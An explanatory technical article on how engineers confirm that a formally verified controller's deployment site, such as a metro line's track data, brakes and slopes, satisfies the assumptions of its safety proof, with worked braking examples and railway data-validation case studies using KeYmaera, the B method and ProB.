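# Checking that a deployed controller's environment satisfies the assumptions of its safety proof

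## What a safety proof assumes about the place where a controller runs

A controller is a program or device that reads sensors and sends commands to a physical system, called the plant, such as a train, a chemical reactor or an aircraft. Where a wrong command can kill, some developers go beyond testing and prove mathematically that the controller keeps the plant out of danger, for example that a train never passes its stopping point. They carry out the proof on a model, a set of equations and rules that describes the controller, the plant and their surroundings. The proof assumes certain conditions, such as a limit on how steep the track is. One proof can serve many sites, but it covers a given site only if its assumptions are true there, so someone has to check them.

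### One proof and many railway lines

*Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, by Falampim, Le-Dang and colleagues, describes how Siemens divides a metro line into sections, each with its own safety-critical control program. Engineers prove one general model correct and combine it with data on each section's tracks, switches, signals and routes, instead of developing every program from scratch. One algorithm calculates the distance a train needs to stop, and its proof assumes a slope between −5% and +5%. The proof does not establish that the real track stays within this range, so for each line someone must check the slopes in the data and confirm that the data match the track on the ground.

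A generic component is a controller that engineers design and prove safe once, leaving the site-specific values open. An installation is one deployment of that component, with its own data, equipment and surroundings. A parameter, such as braking power, is a value that stays a symbol in the proof and is given a number for each installation. Configuration data are the parameters and tables, such as the track layout, that engineers load into the component for one installation.

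The limit on the slope comes from gravity. On a descent, part of the train's weight pulls it forward and cancels part of the braking. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, proved controllers safe for US freight trains and started from a cautious estimate of the braking distance:

v² / (2(b − s))

Here v is the speed, b is the deceleration that the brakes give on level track, and s is the acceleration that gravity adds on the steepest descent the railway permits. For example, a train travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that give 1 m/s² stops in 200 m on level track. On a 5% descent, gravity adds about 0.49 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to about 393 m. On a 6% descent, it is about 486 m. If the controller allows for a 5% descent but the track descends at 6% along the whole braking distance, the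 controller starts to brake more than 90 m too late and the train passes its stopping point at about 32 km/h. These brakes cannot stop the train on descents steeper than roughly 10%.

No controller could be safe on every conceivable slope, so a safety proof must assume some limit on the slope. Automatic verification needs such assumptions too. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues point out in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* that verification can report spurious failures when it omits the software's assumptions about its environment.

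A generous limit makes trains brake earlier than necessary. A controller that always allows for a 5% descent starts braking 393 m before its stopping point even on level track, where 200 m would be enough. Kabra and colleagues therefore leave the limit and the other constants as symbols in the proof, and each railway puts in its own values. According to *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), substituting concrete values yields verified systems for specific railways and trains.

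The division of labour works because checking a new line is much easier than proving the algorithm safe. The general proof covers infinitely many combinations of speed, position and slope, and it takes specialists in logic to construct it. The slope check for a new line compares each entry in a table with two numbers. Falampim and colleagues call this example trivial. Most checks are harder, since a single metro section can have more than a thousand conditions, but none requires proving the algorithm again.

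### From the model to the real system

A proof that a controller works in a model remains mathematically valid however badly the model describes the world. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a file that contains a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and running the proof again makes no actual car safer. Whether the model allows for everything that the real car does has to be checked separately.

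Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the connection between the two a precise form. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes, and they distinguish two guarantees. The abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of the model. The operational guarantee, G, is a property of the real system in its real environment. Four things enter into the relation between them:

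- w, the real system
- e, the environment that it meets in operation
- m, the model
- x, the material used in design or verification, such as calibration logs or training data

Together they make up one configuration, u = (w, e, m, x). With A for the assumption, the relation is:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model has the property, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system has the property. For the train, w is the train with its computer and track tables, e is the line with its slopes and weather, m is the controller's rules together with the equations for the train's motion, and x might be brake-test records.

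The assumption applies to all four together. A slope of 5.5% violates the assumption of a proof made for 5% but satisfies that of a proof made for 6%, so checking the assumption requires knowing both the line and the proof.

Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could turn out to be either true or false. Their survey excludes statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation would count as a violation. An inspector can test "no slope exceeds 5%" with a measuring instrument, but has no way to test "the track is suitable".

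*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar relation for engineers who work from experiments. They compare the conditions of the experiment with those of the proof, within stated tolerances, rather than testing the proved property on recordings of the real system. If the conditions agree, the property carries over. The tolerances matter in practice because a slope measured at 4.9%, with a possible error of 0.2 percentage points, may not be below the 5% limit that a proof assumes.

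The relation is only as good as the list of assumptions in A, and no procedure guarantees that the list is complete. Attempting a proof exposes some omissions. Platzer starts from the claim that a ball starting at height H never rises above H, which is false if someone throws the ball upwards at the start. He makes the claim provable by adding that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls it down, and that it leaves each bounce with exactly the speed it had on landing. He chose the last condition to simplify the notation; the claim also holds if the ball loses speed in each bounce. A theorem prover, the software that checks each step, exposes such omissions because the theorem is false without limits on the starting speed, the direction of gravity and the strength of the bounce. The prover cannot detect whether the equations leave out something about real balls.

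People have to find the assumptions and decide which ones are relevant. Marinčić, Mader and Wieringa (2008) say in *Classifying Assumptions Made During Requirements Verification of Embedded Systems* that this task cannot be formalised, and they offer a classification to help with it. *Capturing Assumptions while Designing a Verification Model for Embedded Systems* explains that leaving an assumption unwritten raises the chance that someone will use the system in a context that violates it.

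### Kinds of assumption and when to check them

Li and colleagues sort assumptions into fourteen kinds, from physical dynamics and actuator limits to human behaviour and the regularity of neural networks. Six broader kinds are enough to plan the checks on an installation.

| Kind | Example for a train | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration data | Every slope in the track table lies between −5% and +5% | Before service, and again after any change to the line |
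| Physical constants | The brakes give at least the deceleration used in the proof | Before service, then periodically as the brakes wear |
| Starting state | The train is still far enough from its stopping point when the controller takes over | In the first control cycle of each run |
| Behaviour of others | Nobody moves the stopping point closer to a train that can no longer stop short of it | Before service, through the rules of the signalling system; otherwise every control cycle |
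| Sensing | The measured position and speed are within a stated error of the true ones | Before service and periodically by calibration; every control cycle by comparing sensors |
| Timing | The controller makes a new decision at least once in a stated period | Before service by analysis; every control cycle with a clock |

Kabra and colleagues write most of their assumptions into one formula, which includes several of these kinds. The slope at every point of the track must stay within the permitted limit. The constants must satisfy b > s, so that the brakes can overcome gravity on the steepest descent. At the start, the train must not be rolling backwards, its air brakes must be released, and its distance to the stopping point must exceed v²/(2(b − s)). The proof rightly excludes a train that starts 300 m from its stopping point at a speed that needs 393 m to stop, because no controller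 could stop it in time.

A safety proof assumes a limit on the time between two control decisions. Kabra and colleagues put a train controller's reaction time at about one second, but note that controllers often keep a decision in force for ten seconds. At 20 m/s, the train travels 20 m in one second and 200 m in ten before a new decision takes effect. In their work on European train control, Platzer and Quesel note that, in general, a design that is correct with instant reactions needs restrictions on its parameters to remain correct on a computer that acts at intervals.

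Assumptions about sensing are easier to overlook. In the model of Kabra and colleagues, the controller uses the train's true position and speed. A real controller has only measurements, so their accuracy is also an assumption, even though the formula doesn't state it. Li and colleagues found that papers in this field often leave such conditions unstated.

An assumption about how others behave can sometimes be another component's guarantee. The train's proof shows that it stays short of its stopping point, and the signalling system has to keep other trains out of the stretch before that point. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as assume–guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify each component locally and then establish that the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the next. The other component's guarantee has assumptions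 of its own, and the chain has to end in facts that someone checks on site.

When to check an assumption depends on how quickly the facts can change, although the kind of assumption suggests a time. Slopes stay the same until a crew rebuilds the track, and Falampim and colleagues report that Siemens has to validate the data again whenever the network changes. Brakes wear over months, and wheel–rail adhesion can change within a journey, so a single test before service cannot settle their values, even if the proof treats them as constants. *Railway Virtual Coupling* (2023), a survey of control methods for trains that run close together without a mechanical link, lists uncertain adhesion, variable brake friction and response delays among the reasons the force on the rail can differ considerably from the force the controller commanded.

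Even a check before service may depend on a model that needs checking. Positive train control is the US system of automatic train protection. The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC Technical Bulletin PTC 14 03* (2020) allows laboratory modelling of the system's braking algorithm to replace live brake tests in the field, provided that the model's accuracy has been demonstrated to the agency's satisfaction.

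Some assumptions can only be checked during operation. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observe that nobody can discharge an assumption about the environment until the environment is fixed, which never happens in an open setting. They propose a monitor, a program that checks whether the assumption still holds while the system runs. The component's specification then has two parts: if the assumption A holds, so does the guarantee G, and if A does not hold, the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. If the monitor first detects the 6% descent when the train is already braking on it, the alarm comes too late to make up the missing 90 m.

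### When an assumption fails

If an assumption fails, the proof no longer establishes its conclusion. An implication with a false condition is true whether or not its conclusion is, so the transfer relation gives no information about the real system. Li and colleagues write that in this case the guarantees "should not be trusted". They also define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. This is accurate for the proof, which needs the assumption, but less so for the real system, because the train may stop in time without it.

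A controller can remain safe even when its environment violates an assumption of the proof. Suppose that on the 6% descent the train's brakes give 1.2 m/s², while the proof used the cautious value of 1 m/s². The train then stops in about 327 m, well within the 393 m that the controller allowed. A 6% climb also violates the ±5% assumption, but it shortens the stopping distance. Platzer's proof about a bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed in a bounce. Every real ball loses some, so a monitor built from the model would report a violation. But because a real ball bounces lower each time, it never rises above its starting height, which is what Platzer set out to prove.

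Kabra and colleagues warn that a controller whose proof neglects the slope of the track, or the time that air brakes take to build up, can be unsafe on a real railway and cause collisions. Trouble-free running is little evidence that a proof's assumptions hold, since a line can operate for years outside them while some unrecorded margin, such as stronger brakes, keeps trains safe.

Whether a violation does harm can depend on details of the component that the assumption does not mention. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of a small program that adds up the distance along a list of GPS points. Both are correct if each line of input holds one point, with a time, a latitude and a longitude. If a new sensor adds the altitude to every point, the version that reads whole lines ignores the extra number and works as before, but the version that reads one number after another treats the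 altitude as the next point's time, and its monitor soon raises alarms. If the line breaks disappear instead, the version that reads number by number is unaffected, but the version that reads whole lines reads only one point and produces a wrong distance, and its monitor raises no alarm.

Ideally, a monitor would react to every harmful deviation and ignore the harmless ones. Sokolsky and colleagues see a way to determine which deviations a monitor can detect, but find it harder to determine which are harmful. An operator who wants to keep running outside the assumptions therefore needs a new analysis of the component, which the general proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

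## Proving a controller safe for every installation at once

A proof that represents the braking power with a symbol shows that a controller is safe for every value above zero, much as one proof about triangles covers triangles of every size.

Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, work through such proofs for a car that must stop at or before a stop sign. The same reasoning fits a train that approaches the end of its permitted stretch of track. Three parameters stay symbolic:

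- b, the deceleration that the brakes are sure to deliver
- A, the greatest acceleration of the vehicle
- ε, the longest time between two control decisions

The speed v and the distance left, D, change as the vehicle moves. The guarantee is that D never falls below zero.

### From the brakes to the invariant

A vehicle that brakes at b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). It stops in time if this distance is no longer than D, which gives the condition

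v² ≤ 2b·D

Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, prove that a braking train stays within its stopping point if and only if this condition holds when braking starts. Their version also covers a point that the train may pass at a reduced speed d, by subtracting d² from the left-hand side.

The condition is the invariant of the proof. It must be true when the controller takes over, which is an assumption about the starting state. It must also imply the guarantee, which it does because v² is never negative, so D cannot be negative either. Every action the controller may take must keep the condition true until the next decision.

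The guarantee D ≥ 0 would not work as an invariant, because a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s one metre before its stopping point satisfies it but will violate it a moment later whatever the controller does.

Braking preserves the condition because v² and 2b·D both fall by 2b for each metre travelled at deceleration b. If the brakes are stronger, v² falls faster and the vehicle stops in a shorter distance. The proof therefore needs only a lower limit on the braking power.

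Acceleration is riskier, because up to ε seconds can pass before the controller decides again. In that time the vehicle covers εv + Aε²/2 and its speed rises to v + Aε. From the higher speed it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop, which expands to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv). The sum of the two distances gives the test that the controller must apply before it accelerates:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ D

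Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed safety margin can replace the second term for all controllers, because the proof covers arbitrarily large values. They also give an easier proof for a version in which the controller reacts the instant the vehicle reaches its last safe braking point, but a real controller of this kind would need sensors that measure position and speed continuously.

The test and the option to brake define a control envelope, the set of actions the proof permits in each state. If the test succeeds, the controller may choose any acceleration between full braking and A. If it fails, the controller must brake, or stay put if the vehicle is already stopped. The proof does not depend on how a controller chooses within the envelope, so one railway can install software that saves energy and another can install software that saves time.

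The theorem prover KeYmaera, which handles models that mix control decisions with continuous motion, takes all this as one formula:

initial conditions → [(controller; plant)\*] (D ≥ 0)

The star means that the controller and the plant take turns any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The initial conditions contain the assumptions about the parameters, such as b > 0 and ε > 0. The formula does not require a specific number for b.

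The same pattern fits other plants, such as the water tank in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), which must not overflow. If the tank holds at most m litres, now contains x litres, and the controller decides every ε seconds, it may choose an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε litres per second. With 5 litres of room and 10 seconds between decisions, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. The guarantee that the level stays between 0 and m can serve as the invariant, because the model lets the controller stop the flow at once. A vehicle has momentum, so its invariant has to allow for the distance it needs to brake.

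### The braking test with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that v = 20 m/s, b = 1.0 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. In half a second of acceleration the train covers 10.06 m and reaches 20.25 m/s, from which it needs 205.03 m to stop. The controller may accelerate only if at least 215.1 m remain.

Now suppose the real brakes give only 0.8 m/s², while the controller still uses 1.0. In the worst case at this speed, the vehicle passes the test with exactly 215.1 m left, accelerates for the full half second and only then brakes. It then needs 256.3 m to stop but has 205.0 m, so it overshoots by about 51 m and crosses the stopping point at about 33 km/h. The controller has followed its rules throughout and the theorem is still true, but the theorem does not cover this vehicle. Someone has to measure the real braking to find that out.

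The overshoot is a quarter of the braking distance the controller assumed, so it grows roughly with the square of the speed. At 40 m/s, the vehicle would overshoot by about 200 m with the same brakes.

A 5% descent reduces braking by about 0.49 m/s² and also adds to the acceleration. Platzer and Quesel account for such effects in the proof with a disturbance that may vary over time but never exceeds u. The test then uses b − u in place of b and A + u in place of A, and the proof requires b > u. With u = 0.49 m/s², the controller needs about 422 m instead of 215 m before it may accelerate.

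A controller that ignores the descent overshoots by about 207 m in the worst case. If the brakes are also down to 0.8 m/s², the overshoot is about 470 m, far more than the sum of the separate overshoots, 51 m for the brakes and 207 m for the descent. Both deviations reduce the available deceleration, and the stopping distance is inversely proportional to the deceleration that remains. An inspector who finds each deviation tolerable alone therefore cannot conclude that both together are tolerable.

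### Finding the constraints and keeping them few

The documents engineers start with often omit the conditions on the parameters. Platzer and Quesel took their model from the specification of the European Train Control System, Europe's standard for automatic train protection. The model was unsafe until they added conditions that were missing from the specification.

One of these conditions concerns equipment beside the track. A trackside computer, the Radio Block Controller, sends each train a movement authority, which names a point ahead and the highest speed permitted beyond it. When the computer replaces the point e₀ and speed d₀ by a new point e and speed d, the train must still be able to comply. This is certain if

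d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀)

With b = 1.0 m/s², the computer can lower the speed from 30 to 20 m/s only if it also moves the point at least 250 m further on. It can check this without knowing where the train is, which matters because radio messages arrive late or get lost. But b depends on the train, so a line with several kinds of train needs a value low enough for all of them.

A failed proof can help engineers find a missing condition. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a car that is allowed to accelerate at any time. KeYmaera cannot complete the proof, and one of the formulas left over is b ≥ v²/(2D), which is almost exactly the missing restriction. The prover also finds a counterexample, in which a car starts 23 units before the stop sign at a speed of 986. This shows that the design is wrong but does not provide a general rule for fixing it. Many automatic verification tools need concrete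 values for most parameters and can return only counterexamples of this kind.

Symbols make the proof harder, however. In its last step KeYmaera decides formulas about real numbers, and in the worst case the effort grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A detailed model of a car's brakes, with separate terms for torque, mass, friction and air drag, would add five variables. Quesel and colleagues instead let the deceleration take any value between a guaranteed minimum b and a maximum B, which adds only one. This also makes the installation easier to check, because an engineer has to establish a minimum deceleration instead of five coefficients. As with the limit on the slope, a cautious value of b makes cars with better brakes start braking earlier than necessary.

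Platzer and Quesel's main safety proof for the train protocol had 14 variables, and KeYmaera completed it in about four minutes without human help. They state that the result applies to all concrete instantiations of the protocol.

### A railway station as a parameter

Sites can differ in more than numerical values. A railway interlocking, for example, sets routes through a station and keeps conflicting routes apart. An operator uses the same interlocking rules in all its stations, but each station has its own layout of tracks, points and signals, so the proof has to keep the whole layout symbolic.

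Reichl, Fischer and Tummeltshammer (2016), in *Using Formal Methods for Verification and Validation in Railway*, built a simplified interlocking in Event-B, a modelling method that uses set theory and first-order logic. Constants stand for the station's signals, its rail segments and the sections in which the system detects trains, but the general model gives these constants no values. Axioms state what the proof assumes about them. For example, one axiom requires that no two detection sections overlap.

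The model has 75 axioms and 17 invariants. From these and the rules for changing the state of the station, the software generates 126 proof obligations, which are statements that must be proved. The tools proved 123 of them automatically, and people guided the other three proofs. The number of obligations depends on the complexity of the model, not the size of the station, so a junction with hundreds of signals needs no more proofs than a small station. However, checking a station's data against the axioms takes more work for larger stations.

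The invariants play the same role as v² ≤ 2b·D does for the vehicle. One of them requires that a route begin at every open signal. The first version of the rule for releasing a route violated this invariant because it could remove a route while the signal in front of it was still green. Reichl and colleagues restored the invariant by requiring the signal to be closed before the route is released. They found and corrected the fault without referring to any particular station.

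Their model leaves out guaranteed response times because these depend on the hardware architecture. It has no equivalent of ε, so each installation needs a separate argument that its equipment reacts fast enough.

### How assumptions can spoil a proof

The square brackets in the formula for KeYmaera mean that the claim covers every possible run of the model. If the assumptions contradict each other, the model has no runs, so the claim is trivially true. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a controller that may choose any acceleration a with a² < 0. No real number satisfies this, so the prover would accept any safety property of that controller. They advise using simple limits that values can obviously satisfy, and giving the controller at least one unconditional action, such as braking.

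A contradiction is harder to spot among 75 axioms. Engineers can rule one out by finding a concrete station that satisfies all the axioms, and the Event-B model includes a demonstration station as its last layer. For a model with motion, they can prove that at least one run exists and ends safely.

Assumptions can also be consistent but too strong. A proof that assumes brakes of exactly 1.0 m/s² covers no real train, but assuming at least 1.0 m/s² would cover every train with good enough brakes. Reichl and colleagues therefore want domain experts to confirm that the axioms are neither too general nor too restrictive, so that the model can represent every real station. If a station violates an axiom that the proof does not need, its owner must either rebuild the station or repeat part of the proof.

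Platzer and Quesel also guard against excessive restrictions. They prove that their conditions on the train's state and its braking point are necessary as well as sufficient, so the conditions exclude no safe case within the model. They also prove that a train can reach any point on the track if the trains ahead move on, which rules out a controller that stays safe by never letting a train depart.

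Assumptions that are too strong can leave the controller with nothing to do. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a car in which ordinary driving software proposes an acceleration and a safety controller may overrule it. If the proof assumes that the software never proposes an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance, and that every obstacle is at least that far away, then the car never reaches an obstacle in the model, with or without the safety controller. The proof therefore succeeds even when the safety controller is faulty.

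They recommend checking that the controller is needed by removing it from the model, after which the proof that the invariant is preserved should fail. This is a modest requirement, since a single run in which the controller makes a difference is enough to meet it.

### When the model removes the accidents

A model can also make a faulty controller look safe by leaving out the runs in which the controller does harm. Quesel and colleagues show this with a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. To make the controller react at that speed, the modeller specifies that the car's motion continues only while its speed is at or below the set speed. The prover then confirms that the car never exceeds the set speed, but it also confirms this for a controller that always accelerates, because the model contains no motion above that speed.

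The water tank model has a restriction of the same form, that the level cannot fall below zero. This restriction is harmless because it holds for every real tank, whereas a real car can exceed its set speed. A prover treats both restrictions alike, so a person has to decide whether each one describes physics or assumes that the controller succeeds. To fix the cruise control model, let the motion continue on both sides of the set speed and require only that the controller can act when the car reaches that speed.

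The problem in Selvaraj and colleagues' example is harder to detect because the assumption looks reasonable. In their model, a car must stop before an obstacle, which can appear anywhere in each cycle as long as the car still has room to brake. Without this limit, an obstacle could appear directly in front of a moving car, and no controller could avoid it.

The faulty controller checks only that the car will not hit the obstacle within the next cycle, and not that the car can still stop afterwards. In the paper's example, the car stands 1 m before the obstacle, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s², and the controller decides once a second. Even at full acceleration the car would cover just 1 m in that second, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and needs 0.54 m to stop, so a real car would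 hit the obstacle.

The collision never happens in the model because the assumption requires the car to have enough room to brake at the start of the next cycle, so the obstacle has to move away. The model discards every run in which the obstacle stays in place, although the controller is meant for stationary obstacles. KeYmaera accepts the proof with the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle".

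Selvaraj and colleagues call such an environment "friendly" and say that the controller exploits it. The assumption was meant to exclude only situations that no controller could handle, but here the controller itself created the situation. Monitoring the assumption during operation would not help, because the alarm would come after the unsafe acceleration.

Their remedy is to require that the invariant implies the assumptions about the environment. The obstacle must then be able to stay where it is in every state the invariant allows. "The car has not passed the obstacle" does not meet this requirement, because it allows a fast car just short of the obstacle. The stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b·D does, because it is identical to the assumption. With this invariant, the proof of the faulty controller fails, because approving the acceleration leads to a state that violates the invariant.

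The corrected controller includes in its check the distance needed to brake after accelerating, which gives the same test derived above for the train. In the example, it would require 1.67 m before letting the car accelerate, so it would refuse the request at 1 m. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this controller safe with the stronger invariant and confirmed that the proof does not depend on a benign environment or on a controller that never has to act.

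Their general theorem also needs a list of the moves that the environment must always be free to make. For the car, the obstacle may stay put or move further away. People have to write this list, and if they leave out the stationary obstacle, the check can pass while the fault remains. Selvaraj and colleagues report that the same problem occurs in reactive synthesis, where software builds a controller from assumptions and requirements. Such a controller can satisfy "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe" by making the assumptions false. They cite a 2014 review of that field's methods that found no complete solution.

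The danger applies only to assumptions about things the controller can influence, such as the room left in front of an obstacle. In these models the braking power b and the slope limit are constants, so the controller cannot make an assumption about them true or false.

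## Checking an installation's configuration data

For every metro section they equip, engineers have to check the track tables against the assumptions of the general proof.

For line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, the developers kept the software and its configuration tables in one project and had to show that both were correct together. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) reports that this was very difficult because theorem provers are not designed to handle large tables. Later projects separated the two so that changing a table no longer required recompiling the software. People then checked the tables by hand, and usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items against 200 rules. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) gives the number of rules as 1,000 and reports that the data kept changing during the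 checking, as figures from the real line replaced design figures and engineers altered the track layout after tests on site.

### From the Ada program to a verdict

Siemens develops its controllers with the B method. Developers state in set theory and logic what a program must do, refine this description until it is detailed enough to translate into code, and prove each refinement correct. A generator then translates it into Ada. In the general model, the track tables are constants without values. The conditions on them are "properties", which the prover may use without proof.

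Falampim and colleagues describe four steps for checking a section:

1. A tool extracts the section's tables from the Ada program and translates them back into B.
2. The engineers combine these values with the conditions from the general model. The values become the new properties, and the old properties become "assertions", which need a proof.
3. Software checks whether each assertion follows from the values.
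4. Engineers investigate every assertion that the software could not confirm.

The tables in the Ada program come from a higher-level description of the track. Checking that description directly would be simpler, but it would miss mistakes made while encoding the tables in Ada. The controllers on board the trains load their track data from text files, so Siemens checks those files for them.

The second step turns what the general proof took for granted into something to be shown. In one example, a table assigns platforms to numbered elements of a section, and the general model assumes:

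for every x in Z: platform(x) ∈ P ∪ {0}

Z is the set of elements, P is the set of platform numbers in the section, and 0 stands for "undetermined". The formula means that every element has either an existing platform or none. The Ada program gives elements 23, 25, 27, 31 and 33 the platforms 1 to 5 and all other elements the value 0. The software therefore has to confirm:

(the table has these values) ⇒ (for every x in Z: platform(x) ∈ P ∪ {0})

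The assertion is true if the section has platforms 1 to 5. If a typing error had assigned element 33 to platform 6, x = 33 would be a counterexample.

### The San Juan trial

At first, Siemens used the prover of Atelier B, the main development tool for the B method, with extra proof rules for concrete values. As networks grew, some tables held thousands of entries, and the prover often ran out of memory, in some models as soon as it substituted the values. When a proof failed, the engineers could not easily tell whether the data were wrong or the prover was too weak.

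For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Atelier B could not check 80 of 300 properties, so engineers checked these by hand, which took about a person-month. For this kind of work, they made huge paper spreadsheets to compare all possible routes.

ProB, from the University of Düsseldorf, is a model checker, a program that tests a formula by going through concrete cases. When the values are known, it can calculate whether an assertion is true instead of searching for a proof. In July 2008, Siemens sent the Düsseldorf team the San Juan model, 23,000 lines of B in 79 files, without mentioning that it contained errors. The team needed until December to make ProB handle the model. They finished a new parser and replaced ProB's simple lists with sorted search trees. ProB could then check that all entries of a table lie between 1 and 10, for example, by checking only the smallest and the largest.

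ProB then checked the properties in 4.15 seconds and the assertions in 1,017.7 seconds (about 17 minutes), and reported four errors. The team first suspected a bug in ProB, but the errors were the same four that Siemens had found by hand. The team had not known about them beforehand, so the agreement is good evidence that ProB detects mistakes of this kind, though both methods could have missed a fifth error.

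*A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, in which ProB was first tested on deliberately corrupted data and found four errors where three were expected. Falampin and colleagues' account deserves more weight because they describe their own trial and give dates. In their account, ProB saved a month of work but found nothing new.

### False assertions on other lines

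Siemens then built the Railway Data Validator, a tool that prepares the files for each section, runs ProB and collects the results. The tool cut the time for checking a project's data from two or three days to two or three hours. It also made it practical to check the on-board controllers' data, which Siemens had not formally validated before and which takes several hundred separate runs to check.

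Falampim and colleagues give these results for the latest version of each line's data:

| Installation | Sections | Assertions per section | False assertions per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers line 1 | 2 | 1,174 | 10 and 12 |
| São Paulo line 4 | 3 | 1,465 | 5 to 8 |
| Paris line 1 | 6 | 1,503 | 2 to 7 |
| Paris line 1, line controller | whole line | 2,024 in total | 12 |
| Charles de Gaulle airport shuttle, extension | 3 | 957 or 1,038 | 0 |

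The line controller of Paris line 1 supervises traffic along the whole line. ProB found the controller's 12 problems in under five minutes, and Siemens confirmed them by manual inspection. ProB also determined whether each assertion held for the controllers of individual sections.

A false assertion does not necessarily mean that the system is unsafe. In São Paulo, ProB found problems in a group of properties that engineers had disabled because they crashed Atelier B's prover. Siemens analysed the problems and concluded that they were not critical. The case for the section's safety then rests on that separate analysis instead of the general proof.

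In Algiers, each section had two assertions that were too complex for Atelier B. One requires that two long lists from the platform data, one for north and one for south, share no entries. ProB showed that this assertion was false in both sections. As in São Paulo, the error was among the assertions that Atelier B could not check, where errors are most likely to survive.

### Why the checker itself needs checking

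If a checker wrongly rejects good data, an engineer investigates and finds the mistake, but nobody investigates if it wrongly accepts bad data. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, places such checkers in class T2, for tools whose errors can hide a defect but cannot create one in the running software. *Who watches the watchers* (Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel, 2014) explains that the demands on ProB rose when companies began to use it instead of a prover, because a prover was no longer there to catch what it missed.

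As one safeguard, ProB evaluates every assertion twice. One routine succeeds if the formula is true, and another succeeds if it is false. ProB accepts the assertion only if the first succeeds and the second fails. If both succeed, ProB has a bug. If both fail, either the formula is undefined or ProB has a bug. Falampin and colleagues acknowledge that the two routines can share errors. For example, a bug in ProB's addition code would give both the same wrong sum.

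The Düsseldorf team also has ProB search for counterexamples to more than 500 mathematical laws, such as the rules for combining sets. Since the laws are true, any counterexample exposes a fault somewhere in the system. The team found one bug in ProB's parser this way and two in the Prolog compiler that ProB depends on. One of the compiler bugs could turn a set containing the empty set into the empty set. Bendisposto and colleagues point out that a proof of ProB's own code would not have revealed such faults.

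Four bugs were planted in ProB to evaluate the tests. The laws exposed three, the tests of individual functions exposed two, and replaying old models exposed none. The laws missed a bug that made ProB skip some values during a search, but the tests of individual functions caught it. This bug is particularly dangerous when checking tables, because the search can skip the faulty entry.

A second, independent checker can catch errors that the first one misses. In *Formal Data Validation with Event-B*, Badeau and Doche-Petit (2012) checked the data of a metro control system with ProB and with a separate set of tools built on Rodin, a platform for the Event-B method. Each took a few minutes to check several million numbers, and their results never conflicted.

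The tables on that metro reach the equipment as binary messages, so Badeau and Doche-Petit checked the messages. One program converts them into readable text for the checkers, and another, which their colleagues developed independently, converts the text back into binary. If the result differs from the original message, one of the converters is faulty.

The Paris transport operator RATP checked the data of line 14 with a program of more than 300,000 lines of C++, which proved too difficult to adapt to other lines. For the automation of line 1, RATP initiated OVADO, a general tool that reads the tables and the rules from separate files. In a first test on data from line 13, OVADO checked 125 rules in five minutes. Lecomte and colleagues note that its evaluator cannot find all counterexamples to a rule and that its error reports can be hard to analyse. Its advantage is that it does not rely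 on ProB, so the supplier and the operator of line 1 each had a checker built on different software.

Validation tools can be less independent than they seem, because several use the same evaluation engine, ProB. It is part of Siemens's validator, the DTVT tool used by the manufacturer Alstom, and the Data Solver of the French company CLEARSY. If two of these tools agree, both may be wrong because of the same bug in ProB.

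Another approach is to prove the checker correct. Boyer, Canva and colleagues (2026), in *A Correct-by-Construction Checker for Validation of Railway Data*, presented such a program at a workshop on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They report that it runs about as fast as comparable unproved tools. The proof does not cover the code that reads the data and writes the results, so the program could still misread a table and check the wrong values. Badeau and Doche-Petit guard against this kind of error by converting the data and then converting it back. The proof is also about the program's source code, so it does not rule out compiler bugs like those in Prolog.

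### When the rules are wrong

Improving the checker does not correct a faulty rule. Badeau and Doche-Petit ran both of their tool chains on the same rules, so a mistake in a rule would have affected both. They found one such mistake, in a definition that should have produced a set of track blocks but always produced the empty set. Every rule about all blocks in that set was therefore true of any data, much as a safety proof succeeds trivially if its assumptions contradict each other.

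They already had a second person review each rule, but found this insufficient for complex ones. For each complex rule, they wrote one to three small tests with deliberately wrong data that the rule has to reject. These tests are quick to write and expose a rule that accepts everything, but a rule can pass them and still miss other errors.

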